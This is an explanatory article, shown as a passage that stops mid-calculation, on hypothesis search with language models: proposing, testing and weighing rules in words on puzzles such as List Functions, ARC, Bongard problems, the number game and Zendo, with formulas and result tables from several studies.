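# Hypothesis search with language models: learning rules from a few examples by stating and testing them in words

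## Learning a rule from a few examples

Hypothesis search is a way for a language model, a program trained to continue text, to learn a rule from a few examples. The model writes candidate rules in plain language, testing them on the examples eliminates the bad ones, and the surviving rule is used to answer new cases. Researchers began building such systems around large language models in 2023. They worked mostly on puzzles, where the designer knows the true rule and the solver needs little outside knowledge.

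Here is a small puzzle of that sort. One rule produces every line.

```
1 3 9 7       →  1 1 3 3 9 9 7 7
9 2           →  9 9 2 2
6 9 2 8 0 5   →  ?
```

The answer is 6 6 9 9 2 2 8 8 0 0 5 5. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) gave people this puzzle in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, and nearly all of them found the rule within three examples. Solving it involves proposing a rule, checking it and applying it, though this feels like a single step. A solver who has seen only the top line might propose "write every number twice". Since 1, 3, 9 and 7 are all odd, "write every odd number twice and leave the even ones alone" also fits. Checking the second line rules out the odd-number rule, which wrongly gives 9 9 2. The solver then applies the remaining rule to the third list.

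To check whether a rule fits 9 2, a solver has to apply the rule to 9 2. A solver that applies rules badly will therefore reject good ones.

Proposing can be much harder than the other two acts. Rule and colleagues also used this puzzle:

```
7 9 0 2 6 8 3 4 6     →  0 9 7 4 6 3
1 7 8 2 5 6 1         →  8 7 1 4 5 1
6 7 1 3 2 0 8 9 4 5   →  1 7 6 4 2 8
```

About half of the participants never found the rule, and the others usually needed three to five examples. The rule is to take the third, second and first numbers, then write a 4, then take the fifth and seventh numbers. Anyone who hears it can confirm it in half a minute.

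In the general task described in *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023), a hidden function $f$ turns inputs into outputs. The solver is given a few pairs of an input $x_i$ and its output $f(x_i)$, and must work out the outputs for new inputs. The given pairs are the seen examples and the new ones are the held-out examples. Induction means inferring a general rule $h$ from the seen examples and then answering a new input $x'$ with $h(x')$. In direct prediction, which some authors call transduction or input-output prompting, the model reads the examples together with $x'$ and writes an answer without first stating a rule. The model may still use something like a rule internally, but nobody can tell what it is from the answer.

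Hypothesis search is induction with many candidate hypotheses. The proposer is the model that reads the examples and writes hypotheses. The applier turns a hypothesis and an input into an answer, and may be a computer running a program or a model reading a sentence. Many systems add refinement, in which they show the model where its hypothesis or program failed on the seen examples and ask for a revision.

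### The puzzles

Both list puzzles above come from List Functions, a benchmark of 250 hand-made rules that turn one list of numbers into another. The lists hold at most 15 numbers, each between 0 and 99. In the study by Rule and colleagues, participants saw an input list, typed a prediction, and then saw the correct output. They did this eleven times for each rule, then described the rule in English. Over the 100 rules analysed, people got 52% of the predictions right, while blind guessing would succeed about once in $10^{30}$ tries. Accuracy ranged from 4% on the hardest rule, in which the first two numbers pick out a stretch of the remaining ones, to 87% on the easiest. The scores are based only on the predictions, so a participant could get a perfect score with a muddled description.

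Wang and colleagues use the benchmark with eight seen and eight held-out examples per rule, so systems can be scored in two ways. Raw accuracy is the share of individual examples that a system answers correctly. Task accuracy is the share of rules for which it answers every held-out example correctly. Task accuracy is stricter and a better guide to whether a system has learned the rule, because a wrong rule often gets some examples right. For example, the odd-number rule gives the right answer for any list without even numbers.

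The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, uses coloured grids instead of lists. François Chollet published it in 2019 as part of a project to measure intelligence in machines. According to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021), he designed 1,000 tasks by hand to draw only on knowledge that people have very early in life: objects, goals, number and simple geometry. Each task shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must produce the output for a new input. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, in ten colours, and the output can differ in size from the input. In one task, the input is a black 8 by 8 grid with one small coloured shape. The output has 3 rows and 6 columns and holds two copies of the shape side by side. A language model that takes only text receives such a grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour.

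Two simplified variants of ARC appear repeatedly in the literature. 1D-ARC reduces each grid to a single row of cells and sorts its tasks into 18 categories. A rule might, for example, slide a coloured block along the row. MiniARC keeps the grids two-dimensional but shrinks them to 5 by 5 cells.

Bongard problems are older than either benchmark and require a different kind of answer. Mikhail Bongard devised 100 of them in the 1960s as a challenge to machine vision, and Douglas Hofstadter made them widely known through his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Each problem has twelve black-and-white drawings, six on the left and six on the right, and the solver must say what distinguishes the two sides. Bongard's solution to one of the easiest is "Outline figures | Solid figures". In a harder one, the sides differ in whether a figure sits inside a second figure that is inside a third.

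The answer to a Bongard problem is a sentence stating the rule, whereas a solver can produce the right output in a list puzzle or an ARC task without stating one. Bongard problems are therefore an unusually direct test of the ability to propose rules, but they are awkward to mark because someone has to judge whether two differently worded sentences express the same concept.

The drawings are also not a random sample. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, describe the problems as acts of communication in which Bongard chose each drawing to rule out some wrong reading, and leaving one out can make the concept ambiguous. They also ran a standard decision-tree algorithm on features such as the position, area and perimeter of the figures. On the problem "large figures against small figures", it split the sides by perimeter,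 which is close to the intended rule. On the problem about figures nested inside figures, it also separated all twelve drawings, but it used accidental differences in perimeter that had nothing to do with nesting. Fitting all the examples is therefore weak evidence for a rule when there are few examples and many possible rules.

### The language bottleneck

Suppose a system answers the doubling puzzle correctly and prints "repeat each number twice, in order". That sentence is the reason for the answer only if the system used it to produce the answer.

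A language bottleneck is a design in which the examples can affect the system's answer only through a written description. Its appeal is transparency, since a person can read the description before relying on it, try it on a list of their own, and edit it. If someone changes "twice" to "three times", the answer to the third line should begin 6 6 6 9 9 9. A system is hypothesis-following if its answers are the ones its stated rule implies and change when the rule changes.

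All this holds only if the applier does not also see the examples. An applier that has both the sentence and the examples can ignore the sentence and predict directly by continuing the pattern in the examples. Whenever the sentence was right, its output would look the same as if it had followed the sentence. In the edited case, it might keep writing pairs.

Published systems differ in whether the step that applies a hypothesis also sees the examples, which is easy to miss in a diagram that shows a hypothesis leading to an answer. In the system of Wang and colleagues, a language model turns each English hypothesis into a Python program, and its prompt contains the seen examples as well as the hypothesis. In one of their illustrations, for the ARC task with the two copies of a shape, one hypothesis was to extract the coloured shapes and "expand or duplicate them according to the specified pattern".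 This does not specify how many copies to make or where to put them, so no reader could produce the output grid from it. The model still wrote a correct program, most likely by taking the missing details from the examples in its prompt.

A computer runs the finished program on the new input without using the examples, so the program is the rule that decides the answer. A programmer can read, test and edit it. It is less certain that the English hypothesis is the rule, because it may have been the source of the program or only a hint.

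### Searching a hand-made language

Solvers built before large language models met the condition almost automatically, because they expressed their rules in formal languages that ordinary code could evaluate. Mitchell traces the attempts on Bongard's 100 problems. Saito and Nakano reported in 1996 that a logic-based learner solved 41, but it started from formulas people had written to describe each drawing, so it did not have to interpret the images. Harry Foundalis's 2006 system started from pixels, produced English phrases, and reliably solved about ten.

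Depeweg and colleagues also started from pixels. Their program first finds the separate figures in each drawing and measures properties such as size, position, orientation and elongation. It then builds rules from a grammar that the researchers wrote by hand, which has filters (solid, outline, large, small), relations such as "inside", and ways to count and compare. For example, the formula LEFT: ∃(OUTLINE(FIGURES)) means that the drawings on the left contain outline figures and those on the right do not. For each problem, the program samples up to 300,000 rules and looks for ones that are true of all six drawings on one side and none on the other, preferring short rules. It also rejects rules that mention things the drawings do not contain. It would reject "triangles or squares inside circles" if no square appeared in any drawing, even if the statement were strictly true.

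Mitchell reports that the system could handle 39 of the 100 problems and found a compatible rule for 35 of those. The search therefore worked well on problems its language could express. The designers had given the system no vocabulary for the other 61. Adding words is not a simple fix, because each one enlarges the space to search. Rule and colleagues describe the same obstacle for list puzzles, where the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length and with the number of basic operations. One learner in their comparison tried programs roughly in order of length, taking more than a million steps per trial, and still performed no better than the bottom quarter of people.

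### Learning with latent language

In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) proposed searching for rules among ordinary sentences. They believed they were the first to treat a general learning problem in this way. They argued that natural language has a far larger vocabulary than any hand-made grammar, and that people have already connected its words to things in the world. For example, nobody can write by hand a program that recognises a small dog, but a network can learn to do so from captioned photographs.

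Their method has the same parts as the later systems, though each part was a small neural network trained for the job. Training uses many tasks that come with a written description. From these an interpreter learns to turn a description and an input into an output, and a separate proposal model learns to guess a description from examples. A new task arrives with examples only. The proposal model then samples a fixed number of candidate descriptions, 10 for image tasks and 100 for text, and the interpreter tries each on the seen examples. The system keeps

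$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{j} L\big(f(x_j;\, \eta, w),\; y_j\big)$$

where $w$ ranges over the sampled descriptions, $f$ is the interpreter with its trained weights $\eta$, and $L$ measures how far its output is from the correct one. The answer to a new input $x'$ is $f(x'; \eta, \hat{w})$. The examples do not appear in that expression except through $\hat{w}$, so the bottleneck is real.

The researchers tested this on synthetic images and text editing. In the image task, the learner was given four pictures that all fitted a concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and had to classify a fifth as fitting or not. In the text task, it was given five strings changed by some rule and had to apply the same rule to a sixth.

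| Method | Images, % correct | Text editing, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parameters for each task, no language | 59 | 50 |
| Prediction straight from the examples, no language | 64 | 62 |
| The same, also trained to write descriptions | 64 | 59 |
| Prediction through an inferred description | 70 | 76 |

Guessing would score 50% on the images, and leaving the string unchanged would score 18% on the text. The model in the third row learned from the same descriptions but did not have to use them when it answered, and it did no better than the model without language. The benefit seems to have come from requiring the model to base its prediction on a description. Andreas and colleagues called this a "linguistic bottleneck" and credited it with better generalisation to new combinations of familiar concepts.

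In this experiment, the benefit of putting a rule into words also depended on sampling many descriptions. On the validation tasks for text editing, a single sampled description scored 66%, the same as direct prediction, while the best of 100 scored 80%.

In the image results, the inferred descriptions rarely matched the true ones. Sometimes several descriptions fitted equally well, and sometimes a partly correct description was enough to get the right answer. For example, if the concept involves a circle and the fifth picture has none, a description only needs to get the circle right. The method was designed so that the answers came from the sentence, but a person who read the sentence would often have learned the wrong concept. The condition on the applier is therefore necessary for transparency but not sufficient, because the sentence must also be correct and the applier must interpret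 it as the reader does.

The text-editing experiment may show a gap of the latter kind. The interpreter's accuracy on the validation tasks was 75% with descriptions written by human annotators and 80% with inferred ones. The researchers attributed the difference to the annotators, who occasionally wrote things like "I have no idea". The search may also have favoured wordings that suited this interpreter, whether or not they would have made sense to a person.

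In a further experiment, an agent searched maps for buried treasure. The system chose the description that earned the most reward and then trained the agent's behaviour directly. Rewards rose further, but once this training began, the description no longer determined what the agent did.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) credits this work with introducing language as an internal representation for tasks that are not about language. The idea had been hard to apply because it required training an interpreter and a proposal model for every domain, on thousands of described tasks. Large language models could already read and write descriptions of almost anything, so they did not need this training.

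In early 2023, however, researchers usually tested language models on puzzles by direct prediction. They put the examples and a new input into the prompt and asked for the output, relying on in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training. Wang and colleagues wrote that September that this worked well on straightforward patterns but poorly on ARC, where models fell far short of people. By their account, the evaluations had asked for the output grid without first asking for the rule. Other methods had already done poorly on ARC. In a public contest in 2020, the best programs solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with three guesses allowed for each, and Mitchell noted that none used an approach likely to generalise.

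## 2023 to 2024: weighing sentences by Bayes' rule

Designers of hand-made rule languages had to choose between a small vocabulary that left out most concepts and a large one that was too slow to search. Kevin Ellis, a computer scientist at Cornell University, tried to avoid this tradeoff in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. His model expresses rules in English and uses a language model to pick out the few dozen sentences worth considering for a given set of examples.

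Andreas and colleagues had also searched among sentences, but their system kept only the best description. Several rules often fit a handful of examples equally well, and a learner that keeps only one cannot represent uncertainty about which is right. Ellis kept all the candidate sentences and weighted each by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief given new evidence. He wanted the model to predict human judgments, including how unsure people are.

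### Proposing, weighing and averaging

The first test was the number game, which Ellis took from a 1999 dissertation by Joshua Tenenbaum. A player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept and then rates how likely other numbers are to belong to it. If the only example is 16, the concept could be square numbers, powers of two, even numbers or numbers ending in 6.

The proposer was Codex, an OpenAI model trained on source code. Its prompt contained the examples and ended with "The number is", which Codex completed. Repeating this up to 100 times and removing duplicates gave a pool of sentences. Codex then translated each sentence into a short Python program, which was run on every number from 1 to 100 to list the members of the concept. The translation depended only on the sentence, so this system had a real language bottleneck, unlike that of Wang and colleagues.

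Each sentence $C$ then received a likelihood, the probability of seeing an example $X$ if $C$ were the true concept:

$$p(X \mid C) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[X \in C]}{|C|} + \epsilon\,\frac{1}{100}$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of members, and $\mathbb{1}[X \in C]$ is 1 if $X$ is a member and 0 if not. The formula assumes that someone picked the example at random from the members, apart from a small chance $\epsilon$ of picking any number at all. Because of $\epsilon$, one example outside $C$ does not eliminate an otherwise good rule. For several examples $X_1, \dots, X_K$, the likelihoods multiply.

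Each sentence also has a prior, $p(C)$, which measures how plausible it was before any examples arrived. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and dividing by the total over the pool, gives the weight:

$$w^{(C)} = \frac{p(C)\prod_{k} p(X_k \mid C)}{\sum_{C'} p(C')\prod_{k} p(X_k \mid C')}$$

The prediction for a new number is the combined weight of all the sentences that include it:

$$p(X_{\text{test}} \in C \mid X_{1:K}) \approx \sum_{C} w^{(C)}\,\mathbb{1}[X_{\text{test}} \in C]$$

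Strictly, Bayes' rule requires a sum over every possible sentence. Importance sampling is the usual way to estimate such a sum from a limited number of samples. It divides each sample's weight by the probability that the proposer would write that sentence, so that sentences don't gain influence just by being proposed often. Ellis used GPT-4 in his second experiment, where those probabilities were unavailable, so he left out the division and counted each distinct sentence once. He was able to compare the two methods on the number game using Codex, which did provide the probabilities, and the shortcut matched human ratings slightly better.

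### Even numbers or powers of two

Suppose the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit. There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100 and, leaving out 1, six powers of two: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. With $\epsilon$ set to zero, the likelihood of the four examples is $(1/50)^4$ under the first rule and $(1/6)^4$ under the second. Their ratio is

$$\frac{(1/6)^4}{(1/50)^4} = \left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}800$$

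in favour of powers of two. If the concept were even numbers, it would be a strange coincidence for four random picks all to be powers of two. Psychologists call this preference for the smaller concept the size principle. Each new example that fits both rules multiplies the ratio by another 8.3.

The size principle by itself would favor rules that are too narrow. The rule "2, 8, 16 or 64" has only four members, so its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two", and only the prior can offset that advantage.

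The ratio also depends on whether 1 counts as a power of two. If it does, the concept has seven members and the ratio falls to about 2,600. The Python program specifies whether 1 is included, but the English phrase doesn't, so a person who read the phrase could treat 1 differently from the model without noticing that their rules differ.

Suppose the prior makes "even numbers" ten times as plausible as "powers of two" and there are no other candidates. After the single example 16, the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45. Averaging over the two rules gives 24 a 55% chance of belonging and 32, which satisfies both, a 100% chance. After all four examples, the odds are about 480 to 1 in favor of powers of two, and the chance for 24 drops to 0.2%.

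People are less decisive, and after seeing these four numbers they still treat 24 as a possible member, though they firmly reject 23. Ellis allowed for this by adding a temperature $T$. The model raises each weight to the power $1/T$ before normalising, which reduces the differences between the weights. In the two-rule example, a temperature of 3 would bring the chance for 24 back up to 11%. Ellis fitted the temperature to the human data, along with a correction for the way people use a seven-point scale.

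### Fitting the prior to people

Ellis compared two priors. The pretrained prior is the probability that a small language model assigns to the sentence as a piece of text. The tuned prior uses an existing network that turns a sentence into 384 numbers summarising its meaning, written $\phi(C)$, and sets $p_\theta(C) \propto \exp(\theta \cdot \phi(C))$. The fitting procedure chooses $\theta$ to maximise

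$$\sum_{i} \big[\, r_i \log p_i + (1-r_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

where each $i$ stands for one test number judged after one set of examples. The model's predicted probability that the number belongs is $p_i$, which depends on $\theta$, and $r_i$ is the share of people who accepted the number, or their average rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Each term is largest when $p_i$ equals $r_i$. Because the model sums over sentences before making a prediction, this needs only ratings, and nobody has to explain their reasoning. One drawback is that a person can read the sentences but cannot read, in 384 fitted numbers, why the prior favours one of them over another.

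The ratings came from eight people who each judged numbers for eight sets of examples. With 50 to 100 proposals, the pretrained prior matched the average ratings decently, and the tuned prior matched them very closely. Tenenbaum's original model considered more than 5,000 hypotheses. DreamCoder, a system that searches a hand-made programming language with the help of a neural network, still did worse after about 10,000. Writing the hypotheses in Python instead of English made the match clearly worse, and so did proposing them without looking at the examples. Ellis held out individual ratings when he fitted the prior, so the test mostly used new numbers with sets of examples already seen in fitting, which is easier than predicting ratings for a new set.

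His second experiment used a much larger dataset, from a study in which Piantadosi and colleagues had asked 1,596 people to learn 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes. On each turn a participant saw between one and five objects, marked the ones they thought were "wudsy", and then learned the correct answer. Some concepts depended only on the object itself, such as "circle or blue", while others depended on the rest of the batch, such as "the same shape as a yellow object". GPT-4 proposed up to 100 new rules after each batch, and the model weighed every rule proposed so far, giving older examples less influence to imitate fading memory.

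The predictions explained 81% of the variance in people's answers, and the model's accuracy was within 3% of theirs. The main rival searched a logical language with 28 basic operations selected by the dataset's designers. It took about a billion search steps and matched people slightly less well. Here the tuned prior was essential, because a logical concept can be worded in many ways and the pretrained prior was very sensitive to wording. When Ellis tuned the prior for correct answers instead of human ones, the model slightly beat people's accuracy but predicted their answers less well.

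The weighted sentences sometimes plausibly explained human errors. For one concept, an object had to be both blue and the largest in its batch. The model instead gave the most weight to "largest blue", and people made the mistakes this rule would cause.

Ellis tested the claim about expressiveness with two more concepts that the logical language could not express, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". Sixteen new participants learned them. Ellis's model, using the prior it had learned from the old concepts, correctly predicted that people would learn the first after two batches. It predicted four batches for the second, but people needed three.

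Much depended on the proposer, but more samples could partly make up for a weaker one. When Ellis replaced Codex with the open model Llama 2 in the number game, Llama 2 translated into Python equally well. As a proposer, it did worse than Codex with few samples but nearly caught up with many.

### Choosing the next experiment

In the number game, the learner is given its examples. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld, Ellis and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a learner that chooses its own examples and revises its rules after each result. They described Hypothesis Search and similar systems as batch inference, similar to importance sampling, because those systems propose rules from all the examples at once.

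The main test was based on Zendo, a board game in which players try to work out a secret rule about arrangements of blocks. The learner starts with one arrangement that obeys the rule. It then builds seven of its own and is told after each one whether that arrangement obeys the rule. Finally, it judges eight test arrangements, four of which obey the rule. The language model receives each arrangement as text that lists each block's colour, size, orientation and contacts.

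The system represents its beliefs as a small set of weighted sentences, called particles. After each result, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the sentences that explain the evidence worst, and the best ones stay unchanged. The system then recalculates the weights from all the results so far and a prior that mildly favours sentences with fewer words, correcting for how likely each revision was. Finally, it resamples, so low-weight sentences tend to disappear and high-weight ones gain copies. As in Ellis's model, the applier is a program. GPT-3.5 writes it from the sentence.

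The weights also determine which experiment to run. For each candidate scene $x$, the system works out how far each possible result $y$ would shift its beliefs, averages over the results, and picks the scene with the largest expected shift:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(h \mid \text{results so far}, x, y)\,\big\|\,p(h \mid \text{results so far})\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new beliefs are from the old ones. Suppose the system holds four equally weighted sentences. A scene that fits all four would give it no information. A scene that fits one but not the other three gives 0.81 bits on average, and a scene that splits them evenly gives one bit. A learner that keeps only its best guess cannot make this calculation, because it has no rival rules to tell apart.

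Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran one version with hard rules, which always hold, and one with fuzzy rules, which allow exceptions. Each fuzzy rule has two extra numbers, which give how often scenes that satisfy the rule pass and how often scenes that violate it fail. The table compares both versions with human players from an earlier study. The last column gives the log likelihood of the human answers under each method, where values closer to zero mean better predictions.

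| Method | Correct out of 8 | Log likelihood of human answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | |
| Language model playing directly | 4.60 | |
| All results at once, fuzzy rules | 4.57 | −1,661 |
| All results at once, hard rules | 6.01 | −2,921 |
| The same, with refinement | 6.18 | −3,500 |
| Revising after each result, fuzzy rules | 5.35 | −1,479 |
| Revising after each result, hard rules | 6.55 | −5,210 |

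Guessing would score 4. Weighing hard rules one result at a time was the most accurate method, beating both people and the language model on its own, but it was the worst at predicting human answers. With fuzzy rules, the system scored about as well as people and did poorly on the same scenes. It predicted human answers slightly better than the best earlier model, which used a formal language and had parameters fitted to the players' data.

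Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that people look for rules with exceptions because regularities in daily life usually have them. The same results could also come from people who had a rule without exceptions in mind and sometimes misapplied it. A noise term covers both cases, so the model's fit does not show which kind of rule people had in mind.

The second test used a machine that makes a noise when certain objects are placed on it. The system had to predict the outcome for every combination of eight objects. Revising hard rules after each result solved 7 of the 20 tasks completely, compared with 3 for batch inference with refinement and none for the language model on its own. With so few tasks, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

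The language model was useful for writing rules but not for designing experiments. The hard-rule system scored 4.72 on Zendo when the language model chose the experiments by itself, below the 5.84 it reached with random experiments. Choosing the most informative of ten candidate experiments raised the score to 6.55, whether the language model or a random generator supplied the candidates.

### The same concepts without weighted sentences

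Ellis had concluded that a language model on its own is not an effective inductive reasoner. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested language models on the same 112 logical concepts and reached a different conclusion. They gave the models the labelled objects as text and had them predict the labels of the next batch directly. On the last quarter of the objects, when learners had seen the most evidence, people were right 83.5% of the time, GPT-4 81.3%, and Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, 84.0%. Loo and colleagues suggest that their GPT-4 result differs from Ellis's because the prompts were different or OpenAI had updated the model.

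They then trained about 2% of Gemma's parameters to reproduce the proportion of people who gave each answer. On new lists of objects, the trained model explained 84.8% of the variance in human answers, slightly more than Ellis's model had, without writing any sentences. A close match to human behaviour is therefore not good evidence that a learner weighs rules in words. As in the earlier studies, a model could be accurate without answering as people do. A version trained on the correct labels was right 92.7% of the time but explained only 57.6% of the variance.

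The network did less well on unfamiliar ideas. It could handle 20 concepts that Loo and colleagues had left out of its training, but these reused parts of the concepts it had seen. On Ellis's concepts of majority and minority colours, the training made almost no difference, whereas his model had predicted that people would learn both. This suggests that sentences are a better way to reach new concepts. But Ellis's sentences came from GPT-4, a much stronger model than Gemma-7B, which may explain some of the difference.

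Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each batch. For concepts about single objects, its labels matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time. The researchers counted a final rule as correct if it fitted every labelled object. GPT-4's final rule was correct for only 44.1% of these concepts, compared with 82.4% for the leading rule of the Bayesian model that searches a logical language. For concepts that depended on other objects in the batch, GPT-4's final rule was never correct. It tended to string together descriptions of earlier positive examples. When the true rule was "same colour as another object", it ended with "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))", which fitted 39% of the labels it had seen.

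Stating a rule also made GPT-4 slightly less accurate. Its score on the last quarter fell from 98.7% to 93.4% for concepts about single objects and from 73.7% to 68.7% for the others. Andreas and colleagues had found the opposite effect, but in their system the examples could affect the answer only through the description. GPT-4 still had the examples in its prompt when it chose the labels. The high agreement between rule and labels could mean that the labels came from the rule, or that both came from something else in the model. Loo and colleagues favour the second reading.

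### One rule or many

Averaging matters most when there are few examples. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people with OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples from the number game. They used a Bayesian model with a fixed list of concepts, which included mathematical rules and intervals such as 20 to 30. They changed one part of the model at a time to see which version best described each learner, and scored the mismatch from 0 to 1, where 0 means identical answers.

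The standard model's mismatch with people was 0.36. Making it use only its most probable concept raised this to 0.60. Removing the size principle, which favors small concepts, lowered it slightly, to 0.33, so averaging over concepts mattered much more for these data. A version with no prior and no averaging, which chose the concept with the highest likelihood, described o1-mini best. After one example, that concept is the set containing only the example, because it gives the example a probability of 1. o1-mini behaved similarly. Given only the number 10, it mostly accepted just 10, while people also accepted nearby numbers and some multiples of 5.

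Newer models can also commit to a single rule too firmly. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with participants in psychology experiments, includes a case with the examples 15, 39 and 35. Only 2 of 11 people thought 41 was likely to come next, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. There are 50 odd numbers up to 100 but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so by the size principle the three examples are eight times as likely under the interval rule as under the odd-number rule. A learner that weighed both rules would therefore have reason to doubt 41. The researchers selected this case because the models disagreed sharply with people, so it does not show how common the problem is.

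### Children, keys and boxes

In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 100 children aged 7 to 10 five minutes to open five locked boxes with 13 keys. A video had taught the children that a key opens the box of the same colour, which was true only of the red box. The true rule was that the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box, and some shapes were visible only to a child who picked the box up. The locks were also stiff, so the right key could fail. Of the children, 66% opened every box, but only 15% could then apply the true rule to new boxes.

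The researchers adapted the weighting scheme to this unreliable evidence. In their model, a key that should work does so with probability $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.8, one failure multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by 0.2 instead of eliminating it. The children often retried a key that had just failed. The model that best matched their behaviour allowed for stiff locks and could invent new matches between keys and boxes while running. It ended with the true rule in about 20% of its runs. Versions that could choose only from a prepared list of rules, which included the true one, always ended with the true rule.

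In a second set of simulations, language models wrote the hypotheses as Python programs. Qin and colleagues do not present this version as a model of how children think. Like the children, this version sometimes opened all the boxes without finding the rule, using programs that combined unrelated conditions for different boxes. DeepSeek V3.2 never found the rule, even when every box was fully described and every key was reliable. Under the same conditions, language models that chose keys without writing hypotheses opened all five boxes in fewer than 15 attempts.

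The language models always began with the colour rule they had been taught, while 21 of the children started with something else. The models' later guesses stayed close to obvious properties such as colour, shape and number. Bramley and Xu (2023), in *Active inductive inference in children and adults*, had found a similar contrast between age groups. When 54 children and 50 adults tried to discover hidden rules by experiment, the children's guesses were substantially more complex. A narrow range of guesses makes a search efficient if the rule is simple, as it was for the boxes, but a rule can gain weight only if the proposer writes it down.

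GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 each worked with ten programs at a time, but GPT-5.2 could open all the boxes with only one, which it revised as evidence came in. With a single hypothesis there is nothing to average, so the method reduces to proposing, testing and revising a rule.

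## September 2023: from sentences to programs

*Hypothesis Search*, which Wang and colleagues released in September 2023, already proposed, tested and revised rules without weighing them.

1. GPT-4 reads the seen examples and writes a rule in English. It does this 64 times, at a setting that makes its responses vary.
2. GPT-4 reads the 64 rules, sorts them into eight groups and writes one rule for each group. In another version, a person reads the 64 rules and picks a correct one, if there is one.
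3. For each remaining rule, GPT-4 writes eight Python programs.
4. A computer runs the programs on the seen examples. If a program gets them all right, the computer runs it on the held-out input, and the output is the answer.
5. If every program fails, GPT-4 gets each program back with the error message it caused, or with its wrong output next to the right one, and writes a new version. There are up to three such rounds.
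6. If all the new versions fail too, the system uses the program that gets the most seen examples right.

Researchers call the fifth step execution feedback because the corrections come from running code. This step changes only the programs and leaves the English rule as it was, even if the rule caused the failure.

Besides the examples, the first prompt gives GPT-4 two other ARC tasks with human descriptions and a list of ideas that might be relevant, such as counting, sorting, symmetry, scaling, containment and copying. The designer of a hand-made rule language has to draw up a similar list, but GPT-4 can also use ideas that aren't on its list.

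The search can take many model calls for one puzzle. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) repeated it on list puzzles in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* and counted up to 257 calls per task.

### One task, three rules

The ARC task with two copies of a shape has three seen examples. This is one of them, with a dot for each black cell and # for each blue one:

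```
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . # # .
. . . . # . . .         . # # . # #
. . . . . # . .    →    # . . # . .
. . . . . . . .         . # . . # .
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .
```

A person picked one of GPT-4's 64 rules for this task as correct. According to that rule, the output has 3 rows and 6 columns, and the solver should extract the shape and duplicate it horizontally. Wang and colleagues print the program that GPT-4 wrote from it, which does most of its work in two lines:

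```
shape = input_grid[min_row:max_row+1, min_col:max_col+1]
expanded_shape = np.hstack((shape, shape))
```

The top line cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains all the coloured cells, and the bottom line puts two copies of it next to each other. This solves the task. The English rule wrongly describes the shape as "a 2x2 square with a corner missing", when every shape in the seen examples is 3x3, but the mistake did not affect the program.

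The summarised rule for the same task was the vague one about expanding or duplicating shapes. GPT-4 used it to write a program that creates an empty grid of 3 rows and 6 columns and pastes the shape at the first and fourth columns.

Both programs solve the task, but they would give different outputs for some other shapes. For a shape three cells high and two wide, the program from the hand-picked rule would produce a grid with four columns, even though its English rule specifies six. The program from the summary would produce six columns, with a gap after each copy. It also has instructions for shapes less than three cells high, which its English rule doesn't cover. No seen example triggers these instructions, and a shape two cells high would make the program crash.

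In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also tried a human-written rule for this task. The rule was to copy "the figure" twice into a grid that is "3 up and 6 to the sides". Most people would know what to do, but the program GPT-4 wrote from it failed. The researchers concluded that the model had not understood what "figure" referred to.

### Seven tasks in a hundred

In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues reported results on 40 ARC tasks. For the version they presented at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, they drew 100 tasks at random from ARC's 400 training tasks. They allowed one answer per task.

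| Method | Tasks solved, no revision | Tasks solved, up to three rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the output directly | 17 | |
| GPT-4 writes the output after a rule in words | 19 | |
| 64 programs, no English rules | 23 | |
| Eight summarised rules | 24 | 30 |
| One of GPT-4's rules, picked by a person | 26 | 33 |
| A rule written by a person | 38 | 45 |

The researchers also ran a 2020 search program that uses a hand-made language for grids and no language model. It solved 43 of the same tasks.

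Wang and colleagues treat the rise from 23 to 30 as a benefit of the English rules. That is a difference of seven tasks. If each method had faced its own random sample of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.23 \times 0.77 + 100 \times 0.30 \times 0.70} \approx 6.2$$

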